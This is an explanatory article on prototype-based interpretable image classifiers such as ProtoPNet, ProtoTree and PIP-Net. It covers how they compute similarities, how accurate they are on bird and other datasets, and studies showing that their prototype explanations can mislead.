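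Suppose there are only two classes, parrot and falcon, with one prototype each, and both prototypes show a beak. In a new photograph, the closest patch to the parrot prototype is at d² = 0.1, and the closest patch to the falcon prototype is at d² = 1. The similarities are

log(1.1 / 0.1001) ≈ 2.40 and log(2 / 1.0001) ≈ 0.69

| Prototype | Similarity | Added to "parrot" | Added to "falcon" |
|---|---|---|---|
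| Parrot's beak | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| Falcon's beak | 0.69 | −0.35 | +0.69 |
| Total | | 2.05 | −0.51 |

The usual conversion of scores to probabilities gives "parrot" a probability of 93%. The explanation is, in effect, "This is a parrot because this part of the photograph looks like that part of a training photograph of a parrot." The network provides the two image parts and the numbers, but the reader has to identify the parts as beaks.

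In an example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matches a head prototype with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matches a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.392. If ε is 0.0001, a similarity of 6.499 means a squared distance of about 0.0014. Because of the logarithm, small differences in distance between very close matches change the score more than large differences between poor ones.

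### Training the prototypes

Nothing said so far ensures that parrots' beaks end up near a parrot prototype. Training arranges this by adjusting the convolutional network and the prototypes together to minimise

classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the last two terms count. To compute the clustering loss, Clst, one takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the correct class, then averages over the images. Reducing it gives every image at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss, Sep, is minus the same average for prototypes of the wrong classes, so reducing it pushes them away. If the parrot photograph above were a training image, it would contribute 0.1 to the clustering loss and −1 to the separation loss.

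The separation loss and the negative weights both discourage prototypes of features that several classes share. If a falcon prototype resembled a parrot's hooked beak, it would lower the score for "parrot" on photographs of parrots. Training therefore favours features that distinguish a class from the others, which may not be the features a person would mention first.

At this point a prototype is still a free vector, not tied to any image. The projection step replaces it with the nearest latent patch from any training image of its class, which is the vector the network computes for part of that image.

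Projection could change the model's predictions because it moves the prototypes. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct class leads the next one by a large enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is nearly 14 points even in the most favourable case, so the theorem covers only confident predictions.

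The last step of training adjusts only the weights of f. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that connect prototypes to classes other than their own. This problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Chen and colleagues use the penalty to push the weights of −0.5 towards zero and so avoid explanations such as "this is a parrot because it doesn't look like a falcon". If those weights became zero in the example and the others stayed at 1, the scores would be 2.40 and 0.69, and each would depend only on resemblance to that class's own prototypes.

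To draw a prototype's heat map, the program enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of its 49 similarities to the size of the photograph and lays it over the image as colours. To get the prototype's own picture, it makes the same map for the source photograph and crops the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels with the highest values on the map. This rectangle is about 50 by 50 pixels if those pixels form a compact square. Because the map is an enlarged grid of patch scores, it can mislead about which pixels those scores depend on.

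### What resemblance costs in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks trained on the same CUB photographs, which they cropped to the bird using the dataset's bounding boxes.

| Convolutional network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
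| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes raised the accuracy of the two older VGG networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 points. Summing the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best networks of the time. The combined score is still a sum of similarities, but it involves 6,000 prototypes. Cropping the photographs made the task easier. On full photographs, three individual ProtoPNets reached 72.7% to 75.7%, and their combination reached 80.8%.

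### Too many prototypes

Even 2,000 prototypes are more than anyone is likely to inspect, and many are redundant. The training losses don't require the ten prototypes of a class to differ. Zhu, Fan and colleagues observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually focus on repetitive concepts. Prototypes are also duplicated across classes. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), points out that some parts distinguish groups of classes from one another, so a model with separate prototypes for each class has to learn the same part several times.

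A long list of prototypes also makes it easy to show an incomplete explanation. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert) reproduces part of a ProtoPNet score sheet for a lazuli bunting. The two prototypes shown contribute 5.34 and 5.13 points to a total of 36.16, or 29% of the score. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prototypes on a score sheet often explain less than half of the prediction, and proposes printing that share on every sheet. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that prototypes with weaker activations are also needed to justify a decision fully.

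One remedy is to share prototypes between classes. A presentation by Zielinski (2023) describes two ways to do this. ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and repeatedly merges the two prototypes whose activations on the training images are most alike. ProtoPool gives each class a few slots and learns which prototypes from a common pool should fill them. It also changes the similarity score to favor prototypes that match one part of an image much better than the rest. Reported accuracies on CUB are 74.7% for ProtoPShare with 400 prototypes and 85.5% for ProtoPool. The two models used different convolutional networks, so the gap doesn't show how much better ProtoPool's sharing method is.

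Another remedy is to base each prediction on fewer prototypes, as PIP-Net does (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023). Its training is also meant to keep one prototype from matching things that people consider different. Before learning any classes, the network is trained on two altered versions of each image to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. A second phase trains the classifier, whose weights can't be negative and are mostly zero. A PIP-Net for CUB has 495 prototypes but uses only about four of them for a prediction, and it reaches 84.3% accuracy. Because every contribution is positive, an unfamiliar image that matches no prototype gets a score near zero for every class, and the model can abstain.

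### Following a path through a tree

Nauta and colleagues' ProtoTree replaces the sum with a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype, and the image goes right if the prototype is present and left if not. For example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. ProtoTree learns its branches from the class labels, whereas some other methods arrange prototypes along an existing tree of categories.

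During training, each image follows every path to some degree. The probability of going right is

exp(−d)

where d is the ordinary distance, not its square, from the prototype to the nearest patch. At the distances in the earlier example, the image would go right with probability 0.73 at the parrot prototype and 0.37 at the falcon prototype. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf has its own distribution over the classes, and the prediction is the average of these distributions, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

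A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues remove branches whose leaves hardly favour any class, which leaves about 202 prototypes for CUB. After training, the model can follow a single path instead of all of them by always taking the more probable branch. This lowers accuracy only from 82.20% to 82.07% and gives an explanation of about eight steps, and at most nine.

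These short explanations depend on absences, the kind of negative reason that Chen and colleagues tried to remove. Knowing that an image lacks a certain stripe is useful only if the reader understands what counts as the stripe. Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes less meaningful, probably because one image patch has to divide very different species into two groups. The path through one tree revealed a bias in the photographs, because the tree used a green leaf to tell a grey catbird from a black tern, which photographers usually capture against sky or water.

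ProtoTree's higher accuracy, 82.2% against ProtoPNet's 79.2%, may partly reflect its use of a larger network pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. The design also appears to transfer poorly to other datasets. In a comparison on five datasets, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists ProtoTree at 58.9% on dog breeds and 17.5% on flowers, compared with 77.4% and 92.1% for ProtoPNet.

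### Removing a prototype

Someone who finds a prototype of a green leaf will probably want to delete it. Setting its weight to zero is quick but can reduce accuracy, and retraining the network may take days. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, which takes a few seconds to find an almost equally accurate model without that prototype.

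The method uses the Rashomon set, the collection of models whose error is close to the best achievable. Computing this set for a whole image network is infeasible, so Donnelly and colleagues keep the network and its prototypes fixed and consider only the weights of the label predictor. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ · (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All the weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around w*. Removing prototype j means requiring wⱼ = 0, which defines a flat slice through the space of weights. Any point in both the slice and the ellipsoid is an acceptable model without that prototype.

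Suppose that two prototypes of a class are near-duplicates, that their best weights are 1 and 1, and that changing these weights by a and b raises the loss by

½ · (a² + 1.8ab + b²)

Removing the first prototype means a = −1. If the second weight stays the same, the loss rises by 0.5. If the second weight increases to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095, because the increase makes up for most of the first prototype's contribution. With a limit of 0.1, the first prototype can be removed only with this adjustment. Without the 1.8ab term, which represents the overlap between the prototypes, no adjustment could bring the rise below 0.5, and the program would report that the first prototype can't be removed. In a real example from Donnelly and colleagues, deleting one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

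Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype support only its own class, which reduces the number of entries in H for CUB from 160 billion to four million. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 combinations of dataset and network they tried, and accuracy held steady as they removed up to 100 random prototypes. Refitting all the remaining weights after each deletion also preserved accuracy, so the main advantage of their method over this simpler one is speed.

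Donnelly and colleagues also tested the method with 31 people recruited online. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, so that the network learned prototypes of squares. Participants deleted an average of 81 prototypes in about 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points, compared with 6.4 points when the same prototypes had their weights set to zero. The squares were easy to recognise, and a real bias may be much harder to see in a small picture.

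A second test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers identified ten of the model's 21 prototypes as duplicates or as focused on something other than the lesion. Deleting nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but the program reported that the tenth could not be removed without hurting performance. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The warning was correct, but the model still depended on a suspect prototype. Proto-RSet looks for models that do well on the training data, so it will not remove a bias that helps enough there. Fixing such a model requires new prototypes, a different network or better data.

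### Prototypes on pretrained transformers

Since 2023, much of the gain in accuracy has come from better backbones. Many are now vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares, represent each as a vector and repeatedly update every vector using the others. Meta trained DINOv2 and DINOv3 on huge collections of unlabeled photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that an ordinary linear classifier on the features of the largest DINOv3 model reaches 92.4% on CUB, ten points above the ResNet-34 that Chen and colleagues used for comparison.

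A new prototype model can therefore beat an old one simply by using a better backbone. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) does not compare its method with prototype networks that retrain their backbones, because the numbers would mix feature quality with the effect of the method. A fairer test compares each model with an ordinary classifier on the same backbone.

| Model | Backbone | Prototypes | CUB accuracy | Ordinary classifier |
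|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2018) | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| PIP-Net (2023) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| ProtoFM (2025) | DINOv2-B | 74 | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| OPAL (2026) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| DisParQ (2026) | DINOv2-B | 1,024 | 89.4% | 90.4% |

OPAL gives the clearest evidence that prototypes need not reduce accuracy. It assigns each class five fixed directions in latent space, at right angles to one another and to those of other classes, and trains the network to align image parts with them. This avoids ProtoPNet's separate training stages and extra loss terms. Carretero and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks on five datasets. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary version's accuracy in 39 of the 45 cases and was at most one point lower in the rest. But its prototypes are directions chosen in advance, so no training photograph corresponds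 exactly to any of them. The explanation instead shows parts of other photographs that activate the same direction. Carretero and colleagues have not yet extended the method to transformers.

ProtoFM, Turbé and colleagues' model, leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains only about 1.3 million parameters on top of it. It has the fewest prototypes of any model in the table and uses about six of them per prediction, but it is 3.3 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier. On car models, however, it was more accurate than the ordinary classifier, at 92.4% compared with 88.2%. It also omits the projection step. Turbé and colleagues argue that a single training patch represents a concept poorly, so they show several patches that lie close to the prototype. This shows more clearly what the patches have in common, but the network no longer compares the image with any of the patches shown.

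DisParQ, which Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) published in October, comes closest to the accuracy of its transformer backbone. It learns 1,024 prototypes without class labels, selects at most 16 for each image and assigns each image location to exactly one of those. A short code records how the part looks in this image, so one wheel prototype can cover different types of wheel. On ImageNet, the model reached 83.2% accuracy, against 83.4% for DINOv2 alone.

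DisParQ gives up ProtoPNet's simple sum to gain this accuracy. A small transformer combines the prototypes, their locations and their codes into a new vector, from which a linear classifier predicts the label. To measure how much a part mattered, Pardyl and colleagues delete it, run the transformer again and see how far the class score falls. Unlike in ProtoPNet, the contributions of separate parts need not add up to the score.

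A more readable model may be almost as accurate. Pardyl and colleagues also retrained PIP-Net with DINOv2, and a linear classifier on its prototype scores reached 88.9% on CUB, only half a point below DisParQ. However, this classifier was not limited to PIP-Net's short list of positive weights. In the same test, *ProtoQuant* (2026), another prototype model built on a frozen backbone, reached 84.9%.

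## Does a prototype show what the network compares?

A prototype network computes its similarity score by comparing two latent vectors, and the image parts it displays only illustrate where those vectors came from. People who see two matched parts and a score will probably assume that the parts look alike, that the score came from the pixels shown, and that they can see what the parts have in common, but the calculation guarantees none of this.

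### When close vectors don't look alike

Prototype explanations make sense only if image parts that look similar to a person are also close in the network's latent space, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet in both directions and found failures in each.

Hoffmann and colleagues changed bird photographs in ways too faint for a person to see. Before the change, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterwards, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with higher similarity. They counted only photographs that the network classified correctly both times, so a user who checked the species labels would not have noticed the change.

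The other test used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves traces that people barely notice. The researchers compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 CUB species, as might happen by accident in a dataset that combined pictures from several sources. The trained network found sensible matches in compressed test photographs of those species. Its similarity scores were much lower on uncompressed versions of the same photographs, and its accuracy also fell. It had evidently learned to use the compression traces, although its explanations showed only parts of birds.

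This can happen because squared distance adds up the differences in every coordinate, whether or not people can see them. Suppose one coordinate measures how hooked a beak is and another measures compression, and a parrot prototype has the values (1, 1). An uncompressed photograph of the same beak, at (1, 0), has a squared distance of 1 and a similarity of 0.69. A compressed photograph of a much straighter beak, at (0.5, 1), has a squared distance of 0.25 and a similarity of 1.61. The network therefore rates the straighter beak as the better match, and people can't tell why from the pictures.

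The compression result is the more worrying of the two because the problem can arise without anyone intending it. People can easily spot an absurd match on a bird, but a doctor who hopes to learn from a network which patterns in a scan indicate disease may not recognize a bad match. Hoffmann and colleagues present their findings as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful. Training on more varied or deliberately altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

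In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) produced a more extreme mismatch with ProtoViT, a version of ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer. Their networks identify bird species by comparing the birds with pictures of cars. The two larger networks lost only about two percentage points of accuracy, and the smallest lost about seven. The best still classified about 86% of the birds correctly. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype seemed to connect black wings with black car doors.

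High accuracy is poor evidence that the pictures explain anything, just as it was for the concept models that were accurate with random concepts. This problem would be much harder to see with bird prototypes, because one bird's wing next to another looks like a reasonable comparison even if the network matched them for some other reason. People look for a resemblance and find one, which Baniecki and Biecek call visual confirmation bias.

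They conclude that prototype networks offer no better guarantee of correctness than black boxes and may give a false sense of security. The car experiment supports the first claim, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces misleading prototypes, because ordinary training takes each prototype from a photograph of the right class.

Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem because they use named concepts instead of stored pictures, although the names can be wrong too. PIP-Net also avoids it because it never ties a prototype to one stored image. PIP-Net is also meant to detect unfamiliar images, but it doesn't always do so. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and bone X-rays and then showed them photographs of birds. The networks treated about 65% of the bird photographs as familiar, and they never abstained.

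In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues list another approach, ProtoFlow, which learns representations that can be converted back into images so people can inspect what a latent prototype stands for. They still consider the gap between human and latent similarity an open problem.

### When the score comes from outside the box

The heat map matches each latent patch to one square of the photograph, but the patch can depend on a much larger area. With successive layers of filters three pixels wide, each output depends on a width of three pixels after the first layer, five after the second and seven after the third. Networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes the area grow much faster, so in a deep network one patch can depend on most of the image. A box around a bird's head may therefore mark a patch whose vector depends partly on the sky.

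Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, define the problem as

Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖

Here s(x) is the map of similarities between one prototype and every patch of the photograph x. The maximum is over all images x′ that differ from x only outside the highlighted region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside that region affects the map.

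The benchmark can't try every possible x′, so it searches for changes that lower the similarity as much as possible. For each CUB test photograph, it takes the prototype with the highest similarity and alters only the pixels outside that prototype's box. It then records how far the similarity falls and how far the box moves. Movement is one minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the total area they cover, so it is 0% if the box stays put and 100% if the boxes don't overlap.

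| Model | Fall in similarity | Movement of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, improved training | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, improved training | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, improved training | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
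| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, improved training | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

If the boxes showed everything that mattered, the first two columns would contain only zeros. In ProtoPNet, changes outside the box removed almost a quarter of the similarity, and an average of 13.5 more prototypes from other species overtook the one in the explanation.

These results come from a deliberate search, so they show how much the surroundings can matter rather than how much they matter in a typical photograph. The models also use different similarity functions, which makes their percentages hard to compare. For example, TesNet measures how far a patch extends in a prototype's direction, while ProtoPNet's logarithm magnifies small changes near a perfect match. Comparing results within one design is more informative. ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0% with VGG-16, whose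 patches draw on a smaller area than those of the ResNet-34 used in the table.

The improved training has two parts. The network processes each training image a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and a penalty applies to any difference between the two similarity maps. This makes training about 40% slower. The researchers also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, which costs almost nothing. (The improved TesNet in the table uses only the rectangles.)

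On birds, the rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity to 5.0% and raised its normal accuracy to 78.6%. On cars, the rectangles alone had no effect, and similarity still fell by about 28%. The penalty alone reduced the fall to 1.7%, but changes outside the box still lowered accuracy by ten points. With both the rectangles and the penalty, similarity fell by 1.3% and accuracy by 1.4 points. The problem is largely fixable in ProtoPNet, although ProtoPool hardly improved.

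Another option is to correct the visualization without changing the network. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPFaith, which replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values. These values divide a similarity score among the pixels according to how much each pixel adds, on average, when combined with different sets of other pixels. The resulting map can include pixels far from the patch if the score depends on them.

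### Does a prototype stay on the same body part?

A prototype that shows a bird's head should match heads in other photographs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, checked this using the 15 body parts marked in the CUB photographs. For each prototype, they drew a box 72 pixels wide around the peak of the heat map in every test photograph of its species. They call a prototype consistent if the same body part lies inside the box in at least 80% of those photographs.

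A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same body part in a large enough share of photographs. A prototype whose box contains the head in nine photographs out of ten is consistent, but one whose box contains the wing in four, the belly in three and the feet in three is not. A network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent. Its stability score is the share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add random noise, averaged over prototypes.

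| Model, on ResNet-34 | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Even on its best backbone, ProtoPNet had a consistency of 31.6%, so at least two thirds of its prototypes did not stay on any one part. The test photographs were ordinary and unaltered, so this result is stronger evidence about normal use than the experiments with faint changes or car pictures. A few well-chosen examples in a paper can easily hide this inconsistency.

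Huang and colleagues trace it to two causes and propose a remedy for each. The first is that deep layers lose information about where things are, while early layers, whose units each draw on a small area, retain it. Their model measures how similar every pair of positions is in an early layer and in the last layer, and training penalises large differences between the two sets of similarities.

The other cause is that ProtoPNet's training pushes prototypes away from features shared between classes. A prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing must not match a field sparrow's almost identical wing, so it may end up representing something other than the wing. In the new model, a class's score is a weighted average of the similarities to its own prototypes only, which removes much of this pressure.

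Most of the improvement came before the researchers added either remedy. They first changed ProtoPNet's similarity function and encouraged the prototypes of each class to differ, which raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%. The new scoring rule then raised it to 67.5%, and the penalty on the last layer raised it to 70.6%.

Huang and colleagues also report that more accurate prototype networks tend to be more consistent, which would mean developers don't have to choose between the two. The table fits this claim, but other results in the same paper weaken it. On a backbone pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, ProtoTree's accuracy rose by 12 points to 82.2%, while its consistency rose only to 16.4%. ProtoPNet was most consistent on VGG-19, one of the two backbones on which it was least accurate. Better design seems to improve both measures, but a better backbone can raise accuracy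 without making the prototypes much more consistent.

A prototype can also have a high consistency score and still fail in other ways. The box covers about a tenth of the image, enough to include the beak, forehead and crown together. And if the patch depends on pixels outside the box, a prototype can land on the head every time and still get its similarity score partly from the background. Elhadri and colleagues find no agreement on how to evaluate prototype explanations, and warn that automated measures like these don't work well for comparing different models.

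### Colour, shape or texture?

Even if the match is in the right place and depends only on the pixels shown, the reader can't tell which properties of those pixels mattered. A picture of a white pelican's beak and neck could stand for an orange beak, a long beak or white feathers.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, find out by altering one property of an image at a time. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or contrast, warp the shapes with a wave, or smooth away fine texture. If g is the similarity between a prototype and a patch of the original image, and ĝ is the similarity at the same position after the change, then

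importance = g − ĝ

A large fall means the property mattered for this match. The researchers adjust the strength of each alteration so that all five move the images equally far in latent space on average. Otherwise, hue might look important only because they changed it more.

To describe a prototype in general, they average its importance over all training images, weighted by the original similarity:

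Σ (g − ĝ)·g / Σ g

The weights matter because many images don't contain the part. Suppose a prototype matches one image with a similarity of 4, and a change of hue reduces this to 2. It barely matches another image, where the similarity is 0.5 before and after the change. The plain average of the two drops is 1. Weighting each drop by the original similarity gives 8/4.5, or about 1.8, which is closer to the drop of 2 in the image that contains the part.

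Some of the results contradict what a person would guess from the picture. One prototype shows webbed feet, but hue mattered much more than shape, and images from other species that matched it well had red feet. Another prototype shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the prototype matched birds with dark and light stripes around the eye, including black-eyed ones. A prototype of a spotted catbird looks green, but the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, apparently because of the dotted plumage. When four nearly identical pelican prototypes were compared with the same test photograph, the properties that mattered differed between them.

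Nauta and colleagues have no correct answers to check the scores against, so they judge them partly by looking at which images match. The properties also overlap, since smoothing an image to remove texture can blur its shapes. And because the alterations apply to the whole image, a fall in similarity may come partly from changes outside the patch. Even so, the method tests the network's own response. A language model could explain the match between the two pictures more fluently, but as Elhadri and colleagues point out, it would describe what it detects in them, which may not be what the prototype network used.

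Other researchers change the model or the display. ProtoConcepts shows several image parts for each prototype, which helps people notice what the parts have in common, but they still have to guess what the network compares. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture during training, so its explanation can show how much colour contributed, but it doesn't separate shape from texture.

### How many similarities guarantee a prediction?

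An explanation must also include enough comparisons to account for the prediction. ProtoPNet's score sheet normally lists a fixed number of the closest matches, such as ten. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* shows why these can be too few, using an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Similarity, photograph A | Similarity, photograph B |
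|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for "emperor" | | | 47 | 137 |
| Score for "royal" | | | 115 | 115 |

If the score sheet lists only the closest match, both photographs get the same explanation, "royal's beak, 8". But the network labels photograph A a royal penguin and photograph B an emperor. The explanation is true of both photographs, so it can't be a sufficient reason for either label.

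An abductive latent explanation is a set of similarities that does guarantee the label. Let φ(x) be the statement that an image x has the listed similarities and that its similarity to every other prototype is no higher than the lowest one listed. If c is the predicted class, the explanation is valid when

for every x, φ(x) implies that the network predicts c

A program can check this without trying every image, because the class scores are weighted sums. For each rival class, it gives every unlisted prototype the value that most raises the rival's score relative to the predicted class's score. That value is the highest allowed if the prototype has a larger weight for the rival than for the predicted class, and zero otherwise. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the label is guaranteed.

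If the explanation for photograph A lists only the royal's beak, every other similarity could be as high as 8. In the worst case, "emperor" gets 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and "royal" gets 40 + 80 = 120, so the check fails. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which has the next-highest similarity at 3, limits the remaining similarities to 3. "Emperor" can then get at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 while "royal" gets 15 + 80 = 95, so the label is guaranteed. The neck patch is evidence for the other species, but it belongs in the explanation because its similarity was low. A reader who saw only the reasons in favour of "royal penguin" would miss this.

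For trained ProtoPNets, the program adds prototypes in order of similarity until the check succeeds. The average number needed was 8.8 for handwritten digits, 24.9 for car models, 41.4 for CIFAR-10, 239 for CUB, and 897 out of about 1,000 for CIFAR-100. A list of ten prototypes was too short on average for every dataset except the digits, and the paper concludes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading.

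That conclusion is a little too strong. An average above ten doesn't show that almost every image needs more than ten, and for correctly classified cars the average was only 12.3. The check also allows combinations of similarities that real photographs may never produce, such as hundreds of prototypes all at their upper limit. A shorter list might therefore be enough for real images, although nobody could prove that with this check. Still, 239 comparisons is far more than 10, and a list that long is no use to a human reader.

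In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to prototype networks with other similarity functions. On CUB, the average number of prototypes needed was 314 for their ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. ProtoPool's number is low partly because it has few prototypes, and 67 is about 30% of them. PIP-Net benefits from a label predictor with mostly zero weights and no negative ones, so most prototypes can't affect most classes. Its advantage depends on the data. On photographs of pets, PIP-Net needed 131 prototypes and ProtoPNet needed 99.

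PIP-Net's 18 prototypes are also more than the handful it normally uses to support a prediction on CUB. A few matches can account for the winning class's whole score, but guaranteeing the prediction also requires showing that no other class could have scored higher.

The distances between prototypes can sometimes be used to shorten the list. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. Its ProtoPNet similarity to the second is then at most 0.06, so the explanation needn't list it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average number of similarities in an explanation from 41.4 to 8.7.

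For networks that divide an image into many patches, a geometric explanation must include the patch for each distance, which makes the lists longer again. On CUB, explanations of correct predictions needed an average of 671 pairs of patch and prototype. Soria and colleagues derived similar rules for networks that compare angles or use probability distributions, but on CUB those calculations exceeded the time limit.

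A long list may be a useful warning that the network's answer is wrong. When ProtoPNet misclassified a car, guaranteeing its answer took an average of 141 prototypes, more than ten times as many as for a correct answer. For wrong answers on CUB, the geometric method had to list all 98,000 pairs.

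## Can a broad category be explained by the narrower classes inside it?

A network can use narrow classes as the concepts that explain a broad one. For example, it can score the fine class "ambulance" and derive the coarse class "vehicle" from that score. The explanation "this is a vehicle because it is an ambulance" is shorter and easier to follow than a list of hundreds of similarities. If a dataset has labels at both levels, as CIFAR-100 does, a developer gets named concepts without paying anyone to annotate wheels or beaks.

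Suppose a network recognises only four fine classes and gives a photograph these probabilities:

| Fine class | Coarse class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Vehicle | 0.30 |
| Pickup | Vehicle | 0.25 |
| Sports car | Vehicle | 0.10 |
| Wine bottle | Everyday object | 0.35 |

One way to get the coarse class is to add up the probabilities in each group, which gives 0.65 for "vehicle" and 0.35 for "everyday object". Another is to take the group of the most likely fine class, which here is the wine bottle, giving "everyday object". Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried both methods in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* on networks that predict only fine classes, and adding was more accurate. That makes sense in the example, because much of the uncertainty is about which vehicle the photograph shows, and this shouldn't count against "vehicle".

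But the more accurate method is harder to explain with a single class. If the network looks up the group of the most likely class, "everyday object, because it is a wine bottle" describes exactly how it got the label. If it instead adds the probabilities in each group, the ambulance supplies only 0.30 of the vehicles' 0.65, and moving all of that 0.30 to the pickup would not change the total or the label. An accurate explanation would have to list all three vehicles with their shares.

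### What a fine class can explain

In logical terms, being an ambulance is sufficient for being a vehicle but not necessary. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, give a way to measure both properties. Let h(x) be 1 if the model predicts a certain class for image x and −1 if it doesn't. Let c(x) be 1 if the image really has a certain concept and −1 if it doesn't. Then

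sufficiency = E[ h(x) | c(x) = 1 ] and necessity = E[ c(x) | h(x) = 1 ]

Sufficiency is the average prediction over images that have the concept. Necessity is the average concept value over images that get the prediction. Both range from −1 to 1.

Feng and colleagues tried the measures on the cat family, Felidae, which covers 13 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, from Persian cat to cheetah. They counted an ordinary pretrained network as predicting "Felidae" whenever it output any of the 13. As they expected, belonging to one of these classes was sufficient for the network to predict "Felidae" and had little to do with whether it predicted "wolf". Belonging to Felidae was also necessary for the network to predict one of the 13 classes, such as "cheetah".

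A fine class can score very low on necessity for the coarse class that contains it. If the 13 classes in "Felidae" are equally common and the network is always right, "Persian cat" has a sufficiency of 1 for "Felidae". Its necessity is 1/13 − 12/13, or about −0.85, because 12 in 13 of the animals labeled "Felidae" are not Persian cats.

These measures use only the model's outputs, so they can't show that the network used the fine class. A network that detected wheels and had no unit for ambulances would still label ambulances as vehicles, and "ambulance" would be just as sufficient for its prediction. The explanation "a vehicle, because it is an ambulance" is true by definition of every ambulance, but it is faithful only if the network recognised the ambulance and used that to get the label.

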